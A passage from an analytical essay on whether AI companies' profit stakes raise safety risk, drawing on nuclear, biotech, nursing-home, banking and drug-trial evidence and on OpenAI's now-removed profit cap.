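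Even with a monopoly and guaranteed prices, companies were unwilling to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited the industry's liability to the insurance available (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). Victims can expect quick payment up to the limit, but the limit does not reduce the damage an accident could cause. The original fund was $560 million, of which the government promised $500 million. A 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion of property damage, so the fund would have covered 8% of it.

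American reactor owners now insure one another through a pool of about $16 billion. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at roughly $190 billion. The pool would cover about 8% of an equally costly accident in the United States.

A reactor's shareholders keep the profits while the law limits their liability, much like the indebted owners in Jensen and Meckling's theory. DuPont had similar protection against losses but no profits to keep. Kierans and colleagues think a liability limit can still be useful if a company gets it only by accepting strict safety standards.

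Japan had no such limit, and its law made the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) liable for all the harm its reactors caused. In 2008 the company's engineers calculated that a tsunami at Fukushima could reach 15.7 metres, far above the plant's defences, but managers asked for more studies instead of building a higher wall. After a tsunami hit the plant in 2011, TEPCO could not pay its victims, which is the judgment-proof problem that Shavell described. The government provided the money and took majority control, though private investors kept some of their shares.

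The Fukushima disaster is some of the best nuclear evidence for the argument, since TEPCO, a company with shareholders, put off an expensive precaution. But the Japanese state had also failed to insist on the precaution, and officials who owned no part of TEPCO overlooked the danger too. Kierans and colleagues cite researchers who blame a system of governance that encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

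### From germ warfare to Genentech

Governments ran the large biological weapons programmes, and their scientists worked for salaries. The United States began its programme in 1943, and President Nixon ended it with an announcement in November 1969, partly because his advisers doubted that the weapons were useful. No shareholders lost money, and no supplier could threaten to take the staff elsewhere.

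Scientists who study dangerous germs for medical reasons usually depend on grants. In 2011 two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health revealed that they had made a deadly bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. They were studying how a pandemic might begin, and critics thought the experiments themselves might cause one. The grants paid for salaries and equipment but gave the researchers no profits. A successful experiment could still bring them fame, a better job and another grant. The teams agreed to pause the work in 2012, and the US government withheld funding for such research from 2014 to 2017.

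Commercial biotechnology gave scientists a much larger reward. In 1976, the biochemist Herbert Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson each put in $500 to found Genentech, which aimed to make medicines with altered bacteria. By the end of the company's first day of public trading in October 1980, each founder's holding was worth about $66 million.

Two months later the Bayh-Dole Act allowed universities to own inventions their staff had made with federal money and required them to share any royalties with the inventors. Since then, an academic who studies a virus on a grant may also receive part of the income from a vaccine, so grant funding no longer guarantees that a scientist has no stake.

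Two rules restrain the owners of a drug company. A patent now lasts 20 years from the date of application, after which rivals may copy the drug. This limits how long the company can charge a high price, but not how much it can earn in that time. The company also can't sell a new drug until a regulator has accepted the results of its trials, which usually takes many years. It therefore gains little from finishing first if the drug turns out to be unsafe.

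Drug approval, however, protects the patients who take the medicine and does little about germs that might escape from a laboratory. American law also gives vaccine companies protection similar to Price-Anderson. Since 1986 it has shielded them from most lawsuits and paid injured patients from a tax on each dose.

The early history of genetic engineering offers some support for the argument. In 1974, before there was much of an industry, leading researchers asked their colleagues to halt certain experiments. They worked out safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, the following year. Agreeing on a pause might have been harder if many of them had owned shares in companies like Genentech. But scientists with no shares could also break the rules. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing a Harvard team to copy the rat gene for insulin, and used a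 carrier for the DNA before the NIH had certified it. Scientific fame may have been enough of a motive, though everyone knew insulin would be valuable.

Coral's *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration* recommends the Human Genome Project as a better model for AI than nuclear weapons. Its history is useful here because a public body and a private company were doing the same work at the same time. Governments and a British charity paid for the project, which published its data for anyone to use. In 1998 a new company, Celera, said it would finish first and sell access to its own database. The public project then brought its target forward from 2005 to 2003 and promised a rough draft even sooner. Its scientists had no shares, but they did not want to lose, and they feared that Celera would patent the genes. Reading the genome was not dangerous, so the case shows only that salaried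 builders may speed up when a rival appears, and that a single profit-seeking entrant can set the pace for everyone else.

### How far the claim about history holds

| Technology | What the builders could gain from success | Who else could stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1942–45 | Salaries and fixed fees; one dollar for DuPont | The President and the army |
| American nuclear weapons since 1946 | Limited fees for the laboratories; uncapped profits for the makers of missiles and bombers | The President and Congress |
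| American power reactors | Uncapped profits in law, but regulated prices for most owners until the 1990s | A regulator, before and after opening |
| State biological weapons | Salaries and promotion | The head of government |
| Grant-funded research on germs | Reputation and grants; sometimes patent royalties | The funder |
| Commercial drugs | Uncapped profits while the patent lasts | A regulator, before sale |

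The claim that earlier builders had no open-ended stake is therefore almost entirely true of nuclear warheads and biological weapons, but false of drugs and, at least in law, of reactors. A defender of the argument could reply that AI should be compared with the weapons, because only they threatened civilisation. That is fair with regard to the scale of the danger, but as products, AI systems are more like reactors and drugs, because companies sell them to the public and most of their uses are beneficial.

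Both comparisons are consistent with a narrower claim, that AI companies are new in combining an open-ended stake in a dangerous product with the lack of a gatekeeper. The historical evidence is weaker for the idea that the stake alone makes them unusual. When private owners had such a stake in a dangerous nuclear or medical product, the law usually required permission from outside the company before they could operate or sell it. Reactor owners needed an operating licence, and drug companies needed approval. Frontier AI companies accepted auditors under the White House accord, but those auditors cannot block a release, at least on the terms Gan describes.

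Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Critics object that a nuclear weapon has one purpose while AI has many, and that private groups do much of the research on AI. Hatz replies that such differences can make a comparison useful, because they help explain why an old policy might fail in a new setting. Ownership is one such difference, but the people who built the bomb lacked control over it as well as profit from it. In July 1945 Szilard and about 70 colleagues petitioned President Truman over the bomb's use against Japan, and the petition never reached him. If nuclear weapons had turned out to be safer than private AI, it would be hard to know whether the reason was the missing profits or the government's control.

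a16z's *AI’s Oppenheimer Moment* imagines what would have happened if a private company had built the bomb. In the story the company's leaders worry about killing civilians, so they offer Truman a bomb that switches itself off over cities, and keep unrestricted ones for themselves. The newsletter concludes that an elected government has a better claim to such a weapon than its inventors. a16z is a venture capital firm with investments in AI, so it has an interest in how people see the industry. Its example concerns control and leaves profit almost untouched. The private builders in it are more cautious than the government, and their refusal would probably cost them a sale.

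Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy and that earlier critics neglected three matters: who has the authority to act, what safety means in each field, and the use of the Manhattan Project to frame AI. The analogy partly holds for authority, since an American president can order a nuclear attack alone and the head of an AI company can make a hugely consequential decision to release a model. Polls find that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, although no president earns a share of the profits from a nuclear war. This suggests that people would worry about leaving such decisions to one person even if AI executives owned no shares.

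Gibbons thinks the analogy fails because the two technologies cause harm differently. A nuclear weapon kills people directly, within minutes of a decision to launch it, while an AI model may do its damage later, through people who use it to attack computer networks or make biological weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) adds that little can stop an AI model from spreading once a company has released it openly, whereas a nuclear weapon needs a missile or an aircraft to deliver it. This difference makes the profit motive more relevant to AI. The makers of the bomb had one customer and no reason to supply anyone else, but an AI company usually earns more when more people use its models, and some of those people will be dangerous.

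### Disasters without shareholders

Some of the worst accidents in both fields happened where nobody owned the profits. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. According to Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet weapons programme who later moved to the United States, a worker had removed a clogged air filter and failed to record it properly, and the next shift started the machinery without a filter. For more than a decade, Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat.

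In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian medical organisation while secretly developing weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. At its height Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, who could earn promotions, medals and better housing, but no share in the value of what they made. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were secretly doing the same, but Nixon had closed the American programme before Biopreparat existed.

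Biopreparat kept going after its own accidents as well. In 1988 one of its researchers, Nikolai Ustinov, pricked himself with a needle carrying Marburg virus and died. By Alibek's account, Ustinov's colleagues took the virus from his body, found it more dangerous than the original, and used it in their weapons work.

In April 1986, operators at the state-owned Chernobyl plant switched off safety systems for a test and lost control of a reactor. The explosion and radiation killed about 30 people within months, and the World Health Organization later estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people might eventually die from the radiation. The reactor's design had serious flaws. An accident at a similar reactor near Leningrad had revealed some of them in 1975, but the authorities kept the details secret from operators elsewhere.

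Soviet managers had financial incentives. By several accounts, Chernobyl's director declared the reactor complete at the end of 1983, before his staff had finished the required tests, so that the plant would meet its annual target and the workers would get their bonuses. Such managers were in a similar position to a salaried chief executive with a launch bonus. Ending open-ended stakes in the profits does little good if builders still lose money by being late.

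A dictatorship that hid its mistakes might have had such disasters under any system of ownership, but Britain, a democracy, had one too. In the 1950s the British government was rushing to test a hydrogen bomb before an international ban could stop it, and its engineers adapted a plutonium reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, to make tritium for the weapon. The reactor caught fire in October 1957, and officials had to destroy milk from about 200 square miles of farmland. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, kept the full report on the fire secret, partly to protect Britain's nuclear cooperation with the United States.

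No shareholders owned the plants that made American nuclear weapons, but the arsenal grew from fewer than a dozen weapons in 1946 to more than 31,000 in 1967. The builders seem to have needed no financial stake to make far more weapons than deterrence required, though the military services and their suppliers all gained from the growth.

These cases weaken the claim that the stake is the core risk, because secrecy, deadlines and fear of a rival were enough to cause disasters without a stake. They don't refute premise 5, that a stake pulls builders towards too much risk, just as lung cancer in people who never smoked doesn't show that smoking is safe. A simple count of accidents can't show how much risk a stake adds either. Private companies ran two of the three nuclear power plants with the best-known accidents, Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and Fukushima, but a state ran the third, Chernobyl,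 which released far more radiation than the other two.

### Why they built the bomb

In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) looks for the atomic bomb builders' motives in Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, to try to understand why people build AI that they think might destroy civilisation. Four of the motives are unrelated to money.

Some of the scientists thought the discovery was inevitable. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, said that people find the deep things in science because it is possible to find them. There seems little point in asking whether anyone should build the bomb if someone is bound to build it.

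Fear of the enemy was a more urgent reason. In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls told the British government that a bomb would probably kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it. They recommended working on one anyway, because Germany might be building its own and the only good defence would be the threat to use one in return. James Chadwick, another physicist, realised in 1941 that some country would build the bomb. He began taking sleeping pills, which he was still taking 28 years later, and went on to lead the British team in the Manhattan Project.

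National pride is a third motive. Countries came to see the bomb as a mark of power and resented nuclear states telling them that only some nations could have it. Pride better explains why governments wanted the weapon than why individual scientists worked on it.

People may understand a danger and still not quite believe in it. The chemist Frederick Soddy said in 1904 that whoever controlled the energy in atoms could destroy the earth, but did not think it likely. Tallarita similarly admits that he has worried about AI since 2015 without making any real change to his life.

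Tallarita finds these reasons "eerily similar" to the ones AI developers give today, and concludes that someone will very probably build superintelligent AI if it is possible. The essay relies on one book, and people who helped make a terrible weapon may remember their motives as better than they were. Still, the bomb builders held these beliefs without owning shares, so an AI executive who says a rival would build the technology anyway isn't necessarily speaking from financial interest. Owning shares could make the belief harder to give up when the evidence changes, but the Manhattan Project shows that people can be slow to change course even when they own none.

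Many of the scientists joined the project because they feared a German bomb, but that fear had largely gone before they finished, as an opinion article at Common Dreams points out. By late 1944, people with access to the intelligence could see that Germany was not close to having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos that December and was the only scientist to resign on grounds of conscience. None of the scientists would have given up a fortune by leaving. Some stayed because the war with Japan was still going on, and others because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work.

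## Are organisations less safe when their operators own the profits?

Chernobyl and Fukushima differed in country, design and regulator as well as ownership, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of ownership. Economists have got closer to an answer by studying similar organisations before and after a change in who owned them or how they paid their managers.

### Nuclear plants that changed owners

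From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent companies. These companies sold electricity at market prices instead of regulated ones and kept the extra profit when a reactor ran well. Some policymakers feared the new owners would cut corners on safety.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared how safety changed at the reactors that utilities sold with how it changed at those they kept, with roughly 50 reactors in each group. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected every plant, such as new national rules. Hausman counted fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and unplanned changes in power that pointed to a malfunction, and also looked at workers' radiation doses. All four fell at the sold reactors relative to the others, while their output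 rose by about 10 percentage points. The estimates are imprecise because unsafe events are rare, so they are better evidence that safety didn't get much worse than that it improved.

Hausman's explanation is that accidents cost the new owners money. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour loses almost $1 million in revenue each day it is idle. An owner who keeps the profits therefore has a reason to replace a worn pump before it fails. A utility that could pass its costs on to customers had less reason to do so.

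Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis after correcting what they saw as errors in the data and method. They found a much smaller improvement, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero if they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply the same year. Neither side found that safety got worse, though estimates this imprecise could miss a modest decline.

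In *Unbundling the Atom*, Benson (2019) extended the research to reactors in 38 countries, expecting reliability to improve most where reforms let owners keep extra revenue and savings from avoided costs. Reliability improved greatly in the United States and Canada, but little or not at all elsewhere. Reliability is also only loosely related to safety, since a plant can run for more hours either because its owner maintains it well or because they put off repairs.

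Regulators may account for some of the American success. According to *Uranium Triangle* (2022), reactors that had longer reviews before they were licensed to operate later had lower rates of reportable safety events, even after allowing for many other factors. This is only a correlation, since the regulator did not choose plants for long reviews at random. But Hausman also thinks the result for the sold reactors depends on a regulator strong enough to shut an unsafe plant. She warns that the result might not hold for a plant close to retirement, because its owner has few future profits to protect.

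### Nursing homes under private equity

Private equity firms buy companies, largely with borrowed money, and usually sell them within three to seven years. Fund managers typically keep 20% of any profit, so they have a stronger and more urgent reason to raise profits than most owners have.

In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2021), Gupta, Howell and colleagues studied about 12,400 American nursing homes, including 1,674 that private equity firms bought. They followed 4.2 million patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Most were recovering from a hospital stay. About one in six patients died in the nursing home or within 90 days of leaving it.

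After a purchase, a home's death rate rose by 2% relative to the other homes. But the new owners admitted healthier patients, which would hide some of the harm. Patients tend to choose a home near where they live, and how close they live to a private equity home seems to have little to do with how ill they are. Comparing patients by that distance raised the estimated increase to 11%, or about 18 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients.

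Staffing records suggest that one cause was a 3% fall in the hours worked per patient by nursing assistants, who wash patients and help them move about. Homes maintained or increased the number of registered nurses, who have the most training. The extra deaths were mainly among lower-risk patients. An earlier version of the paper, *Does private equity investment in healthcare benefit patients*, estimated a 10% rise in deaths, which implied 20,150 extra deaths over twelve years.

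The estimate is 2% or 11%, depending on the method. The larger figure comes from patients whose choice of home depended on distance, although a further analysis gave a similar average for the other patients in the study. The researchers could not fully rule out that private equity firms chose homes that would have changed anyway. A spokeswoman for the industry's trade group told CBS News that the study was inconsistent with other recent research, particularly on the pandemic. Gupta and colleagues cite two studies in which private equity homes did as well as others or better against Covid-19, but their own data end before the pandemic began.

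A more important limitation for the argument about AI is that every home in the study was for-profit. The study therefore compares owners with stronger and weaker profit incentives, and doesn't show what would happen if nobody owned the profits. Private equity also brings debt. The Carlyle Group bought the nursing home chain HCR ManorCare in 2007 for about $6.3 billion, three-quarters of it borrowed, and sold the buildings four years later for $6.1 billion. The chain then had to pay rent on its homes, and went bankrupt in 2018. A home in that position might cut staff even if its owners had no further profits to gain.

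Newer work shows that the effect depends on local competition. *Private Equity, Consumers, and Competition* (Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, 2026) compared staffing at nursing homes bought by private equity firms with staffing at similar homes. Where a home had many local competitors, the new owners spent $2.08 more on staff per patient per day. Where it had few, they hired more registered nurses but paid for them entirely by cutting other nursing staff. The difference also appeared between homes that the same firm had bought in the same deal, so it can't simply reflect differences between buyers.

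In December 2008 the government began publishing a rating of one to five stars for each home. Private equity homes responded more than others, raising registered nurses' share of staffing by an extra 17% of its average level. They also cut licensed practical nurses, who have less training than registered nurses but more than assistants. The rating gave a home no more credit for a practical nurse than for a cheaper assistant, so the owners were saving money on training that the government didn't measure. Gandhi and colleagues measured mainly staffing, so their results don't show how many lives the better-staffed homes saved.

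The findings for hospitals are closer to those for nursing homes with little competition. Portside reported on a study in which 49 hospitals bought by private equity firms had fewer staff, and paid them less, than 293 hospitals that such firms had not bought.

### Bank chiefs with fortunes at stake

If owners are careful with their own property, banks whose chief executives held a lot of the bank's stock should have come through the 2008 crisis better than banks whose chief executives held little. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) tested this on roughly 100 large American banks and other lenders. The median chief executive had shares and options worth more than eight times a year's pay.

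Banks whose chief executives had the most to lose did no better, and by some measures did worse. The researchers measured how many dollars each chief executive would gain if the share price rose by 1%. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much the banks differed) in that figure was associated with a stock return 9.6 percentage points lower during 2007 and 2008. Larger cash bonuses and more options were not associated with worse results.

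The chiefs did not sell their shares before the crash, and many lost fortunes. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that the chiefs probably took risks they thought were good for shareholders and did not foresee the crash. The finding is a correlation from a single crisis, and a bad return can reflect bad luck as well as recklessness. The study examined share sales only from 2007 onward, but many chiefs had been collecting bonuses and selling shares for years before that. It measured outcomes by shareholders' losses, which are a poor measure of the harm to taxpayers and people who lost their jobs.

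Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú later studied which large American financial firms failed between 2007 and 2010. A firm was more likely to fail if its chief executive's wealth depended more on the share price, but only if the firm was heavily in debt. Jensen and Meckling's theory predicts this, because shareholders in an indebted firm gamble partly with their lenders' money. Frontier AI companies can be in a similar position even with little debt, since the public would bear most of the losses in a catastrophe.

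The bank results also weaken the common reassurance that AI founders with billions at stake will be careful. The median bank chief owned 0.4% of the bank, or 1% including options they could already exercise, while each of Anthropic's founders holds about 1.4% of Anthropic. A large stake gives its holder a reason to look for danger but doesn't ensure that they will recognise it.

### When companies cut stock options

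A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. If the share price falls below that level, the option becomes worthless, but its holder loses nothing more if the price keeps falling. In theory, this encourages managers to gamble. Simply comparing companies can't prove that it does, because risky companies may choose to pay in options.

An accounting change provided a better test. From December 2005, American companies had to count the cost of options as an expense, and most of them granted far fewer. Their reasons had little to do with how much risk they wanted to take. *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking* (Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu, 2012) found little evidence that companies then invested or borrowed more cautiously. But many companies gave managers more shares when they cut options, so the study can't isolate the effect of the options.

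Studies of narrower decisions did find an effect. *The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk Management* covers oil and gas companies, which can protect themselves from falling prices by agreeing on a selling price in advance. After the change, companies that had paid their chief executives in options did this far more than similar companies that had not. Pryshchepa, in *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe*, also found that managers became more cautious when their option incentives weakened, and considers this bad for shareholders unless a company finds another way to encourage useful risks.

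These studies measure financial risk rather than safety. An oil company that fixes its selling price protects its owners from a bad year, but does nothing to prevent a spill. The studies do suggest that pay can change how much risk a manager takes. According to *Swinging for the fences*, chief executives with many stock options made bolder investments and produced more big losses than big gains.

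The evidence on options applies only loosely to Anthropic's staff. The share price would have to fall 97% from its first-day close before their average option became worthless, so these options behave almost like ordinary shares. The results for bank chiefs' shareholdings are probably more relevant.

### Companies that test their own products

Drug companies often pay for the trials that decide whether they can sell a drug. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues published a review for Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical studies. It covered 75 papers comparing manufacturer-funded trials of drugs and medical devices with trials that had other funding. The manufacturer-funded trials were 27% more likely to report that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The figures for side effects were too uncertain to show a difference.

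The company-funded trials did no worse on the usual quality checks. A company can still influence the result by comparing its drug with a weak rival or by leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation, because companies prefer to fund trials of drugs that already look promising. The review measured what researchers reported, not whether patients were harmed.

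The review is relevant to AI because AI companies do much of the safety testing of their own models. Drug trials have registered plans, agreed measures of success and a regulator who reads the results, but the source of funding still seems to affect what they report. Tests for dangerous behaviour in AI have fewer fixed standards, which gives a company more room to interpret the results in its own favour.

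### When do profits protect safety?

These results suggest that owners protect safety when an accident would destroy something they own and inspectors can see failures, but cut it when quality is hard to observe and other people bear the harm. The table compares this explanation with the evidence, including three results on private equity in other industries that Gandhi and colleagues cite.

| Setting | Who suffers from poor safety or quality | Can outsiders see it? | Result of a stronger claim on profits |
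|---|---|---|---|
| Minor faults at American reactors | The owner, through lost output | Yes, inspectors can | No worse, perhaps better |
| Restaurants | Customers, and the owner if they stop coming | Yes | Safer food |
| Workplaces | Workers, and partly the employer | Partly, through injury records | Safer work |
| Nursing homes with many competitors | Patients, and the owner if they go elsewhere | Partly | More spending on staff |
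| Nursing homes with few competitors | Patients | Partly | More registered nurses, fewer other staff |
| Colleges | Students and taxpayers | Hardly | Lower quality |
| Banks deep in debt | Owners, lenders and taxpayers | Poorly | More failures |

Most of the rows fit, but they are weak confirmation because it is easy to find a pattern in a handful of industries after seeing the results. The nursing home ratings are a better test because the owners and the industry stayed the same while the government made quality easier to see. The homes with the strongest profit motive improved the most. Hausman's dissertation, *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, warns that such effects are "highly context-dependent", although some of the mechanisms may apply beyond nuclear power.

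This explanation is incomplete, because an owner's fear of loss protects other people only if the owner can see the danger in time. The banks' chief executives stood to lose a great deal of their own money, which should have made them careful, and regulators inspected the banks regularly. But neither group understood how dangerous the mortgage investments were.

### How far frontier AI fits

Some accidents would damage a frontier AI company's business. If its model deletes a customer's files, the customer may leave, much as a reactor's owner loses a day's sales when a pump breaks. Owning the profits probably makes a company more careful about failures of this kind.

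The incentive is much weaker when the victim is not a customer. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write software that shuts down a hospital. The hospital may never learn which model the criminal used, and the company that built it may lose no customers. Unless a court or regulator makes the company pay, the harm barely affects its profits.

Inspection is also weaker than in nuclear power. Hausman's explanation relies on a regulator that can close a plant, whereas the auditors under the White House accord seem to have no power to block a release.

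Competition may offer less protection in AI than in nursing homes, where it improved staffing, because it can reward only the qualities that customers notice. Customers can tell whether a model writes good code, but not whether it adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. A public safety rating could help, though companies might then do well on the published tests and neglect dangers that nobody thought to test, as the nursing homes did with practical nurses.

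Hausman's warning about plants close to retirement may also apply to an AI company that expects to fall behind its rivals, because it also has fewer future profits to protect.

### Harms that no owner could pay for

None of these studies covers an accident too large for any owner to pay for, mainly because such accidents are rare. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015) gives a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years, with 388 reactors running worldwide. At that rate, 50 reactors running for ten years would have a 0.6% to 1.5% chance of such an accident. Even if selling them had doubled the risk, the chance would have been at most about 3%. A researcher comparing sold and unsold reactors would almost certainly have counted no disasters in either group.

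Researchers therefore count small failures and assume that plants with fewer of them are less likely to have a disaster. Hausman states this assumption openly and says that the most important risk, catastrophe, can't be measured directly. The assumption may fail, since *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* reports that nuclear accidents have become rarer but more severe.

The profit motive could reduce small malfunctions without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. An owner who loses money whenever a reactor stops will replace its worn pumps, and small malfunctions will become rarer. But a higher sea wall produces no extra electricity in an ordinary year, and the worst flood would cost far more than the owner could ever pay, so the owner has less financial reason to build one. An owner who maintained the pumps perfectly but never built the wall would look safe in every study of this kind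 until a flood came.

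## What would a limit on returns, or more liability, change?

Limiting what builders gain from success, or making them pay more for failure, can change their incentives even if they remain owners. In the launch example, the owners would accept an added risk of 50%, which is their $500 billion gain divided by the $1 trillion they could lose. A limit on returns would lower that percentage by reducing the gain, as would more liability by increasing the loss. OpenAI limited its returns from 2019 to 2025.

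### OpenAI's profit cap

In March 2019 OpenAI, until then a nonprofit, set up what it called a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019) to raise the billions of dollars it expected to need for computing power and staff. Investors and employees could receive returns up to a limit, and the nonprofit would own everything beyond it. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their money, which OpenAI justified by the risk they were taking.

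OpenAI said at the time that it adopted the cap so that most of the value it created would benefit everyone. It later added that the cap encouraged investors and employees to balance "commerciality with safety and sustainability, rather than focusing on pure profit-maximization", in a description quoted by the legal scholar Gad Weiss in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026).

OpenAI negotiated the limit separately with each investor and expected to set lower limits for later investors. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not in the first round, and Weiss cites a rumour that returns on its $1 billion investment that year were capped at 20 times the investment, or $20 billion. According to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", apparently meaning the cap for new investors.

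The post also cites 2023 press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a rule OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a 100-fold cap would double in less than four years and pass 600-fold after ten (100 × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 619). A $10 million investment could then return up to $6.2 billion instead of $1 billion. After 30 years the cap would be nearly 24,000-fold, a return that hardly any investment in history has reached.

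### Why OpenAI removed it

Investors in a $6.6 billion funding round in late 2024 made their money conditional on OpenAI removing the cap within two years, according to a Reuters report that Weiss cites. In May 2025 Altman told staff that the cap would go, in a letter that OpenAI (2025) published. He wrote that it had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many strong AI companies. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.)

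Ten days later, OpenAI gave California's attorney general a more practical reason. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), it complained that it could not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests", and that many potential investors had turned it down as a result. Meanwhile, its rivals were raising or spending tens of billions of dollars. OpenAI did not say whether those investors objected to the cap, the nonprofit's control or just the complexity.

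OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 ended the cap. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders now own the same ordinary stock. The nonprofit has a 26% stake and a warrant in place of its right to returns above the cap. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor (2025), valued the stake at about $130 billion and called the nonprofit one of the best-resourced philanthropic organisations ever.

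Critics thought the public had lost far more than it received. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by former OpenAI employees, lawyers and AI researchers, noted in *An Open Letter* (2025) that Altman had told Congress in May 2023 that profit was "capped by binding legal commitments". Those commitments ended two and a half years after his testimony. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had previously held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion.

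Using the economist Anton Korinek's assumptions about the value of AGI, the newsletter Obsolete estimates that OpenAI could be worth $30.9 trillion if it succeeded on the largest scale. Under the cap, the nonprofit would have received the overwhelming majority of that value and Microsoft less than 1%. The nonprofit's 26% stake would be worth about $8 trillion at that valuation, before any dilution and without the warrant.

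Obsolete also rejects Altman's reason for dropping the cap, arguing that if competition had ruled out enormous profits, the cap would never have applied and investors would have had no reason to fight it. But investors can care about an unlikely outcome if the return is large enough. A 5% chance of a 1,000-fold return is worth 50 times the investment on average, and a 100-fold cap reduces that to five times. Later investors had lower caps, which they could reach without OpenAI dominating the industry. Someone who invested in 2023 at a valuation of $29 billion with a fivefold cap would have reached the cap at a valuation of $145 billion, ignoring dilution, and OpenAI was worth $157 billion by October 2024. Altman's reason is therefore more convincing for these investors than for the first ones.

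The economist Luigi Zingales, whom Obsolete quotes, thought a 100-fold cap did not really limit OpenAI's ability to raise money. OpenAI's fundraising before 2024 supports him, since Microsoft alone committed up to $13 billion under a cap. The conditions investors set in 2024 suggest that a cap had become a limit by then, at least for the sums OpenAI wanted.

Most of this dispute is about who should receive the wealth. For the argument about risk, it matters more that the cap moved the open-ended stake to the nonprofit, which also controlled the company, instead of abolishing it. The directors could not keep the money, but they would have had more to give away if OpenAI had made an enormous profit, since an ordinary one would have left no excess above the cap.

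The warrant may create a similar incentive. It pays out if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold, and Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) warns that this could lead the nonprofit to favour speed when deciding whether a model is safe to release. But OpenAI says the payout depends on the share price at the end of 15 years, so launching a model a few months early would increase the payout only if the head start lasted until 2040.

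### When a cap changes behaviour

A cap on returns restrains only people who are close to reaching it, and OpenAI's was probably too high to influence many people for most of the time it was in force. OpenAI had the cap when it released ChatGPT in November 2022 and helped set off the present race, but that is poor evidence against caps in general, because hardly anyone at the company could have been close to reaching the cap by then.

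Investors who are due the maximum under a fixed cap still benefit from speed until they are paid, because they would rather have $1 billion this year than in ten years. The reported 20% rule would have reduced that benefit, since an investor at the cap who waited a year could have received $1.2 billion instead. The rule weakened OpenAI's promise to the public, but it might also have made investors more patient.

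Weiss gives an example in which a cap turns an investor against safety. Two shareholders each own half of a company worth $100 million, and both must approve a new safety feature. The feature is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, or to reduce it to $90 million, because of its cost. It adds $5 million on average, so the uncapped shareholder gains $2.5 million and approves. The other shareholder's choice depends on the cap:

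| Cap on the shareholder's payout | Payout if the feature pays off | Payout if it doesn't | Change in average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | None |
| $50 million | $50 million | $45 million | Down $2.5 million |
| $500 million | $60 million | $45 million | Up $2.5 million |

With the middle cap, the shareholder can lose money from the feature but can't gain any, so they will oppose it unless they care enough about the public benefit. With the lowest cap, they have no financial interest either way, so even a slight concern for the public would lead them to support it.

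This result depends on the safety feature being a financial gamble, but many safety measures are more like insurance. Suppose the same company has a 10% chance of an accident that would make it worthless, and could prevent it by spending $20 million. Without the measure, the uncapped shareholder would receive $45 million on average. With it, they would receive $40 million, so they oppose it. A shareholder with a cap of $40 million would receive $36 million on average without the measure and $40 million with it, so they support it. The measure costs the capped shareholder nothing because the money comes out of the excess over the cap, which would have gone to the nonprofit.

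But the excess could just as easily be used to speed up development. Owners who have reached the cap lose nothing if managers spend it on bigger data centres and faster research, and OpenAI had warned its investors that it might reinvest all its cash. Managers who want power, or who want to be remembered for building AGI first, might prefer to spend it that way, and a cap doesn't limit either motive.

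### Ways around a cap

Weiss's main objection is that many owners can profit from an AI company without receiving a return on their shares. Deals that included corporate investors, such as Microsoft and Google, accounted for 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI start-ups in 2023. These investors often want early access to technology or new customers for their own products. In a survey of 79 corporate investment units, only 11% ranked financial returns above such strategic aims.

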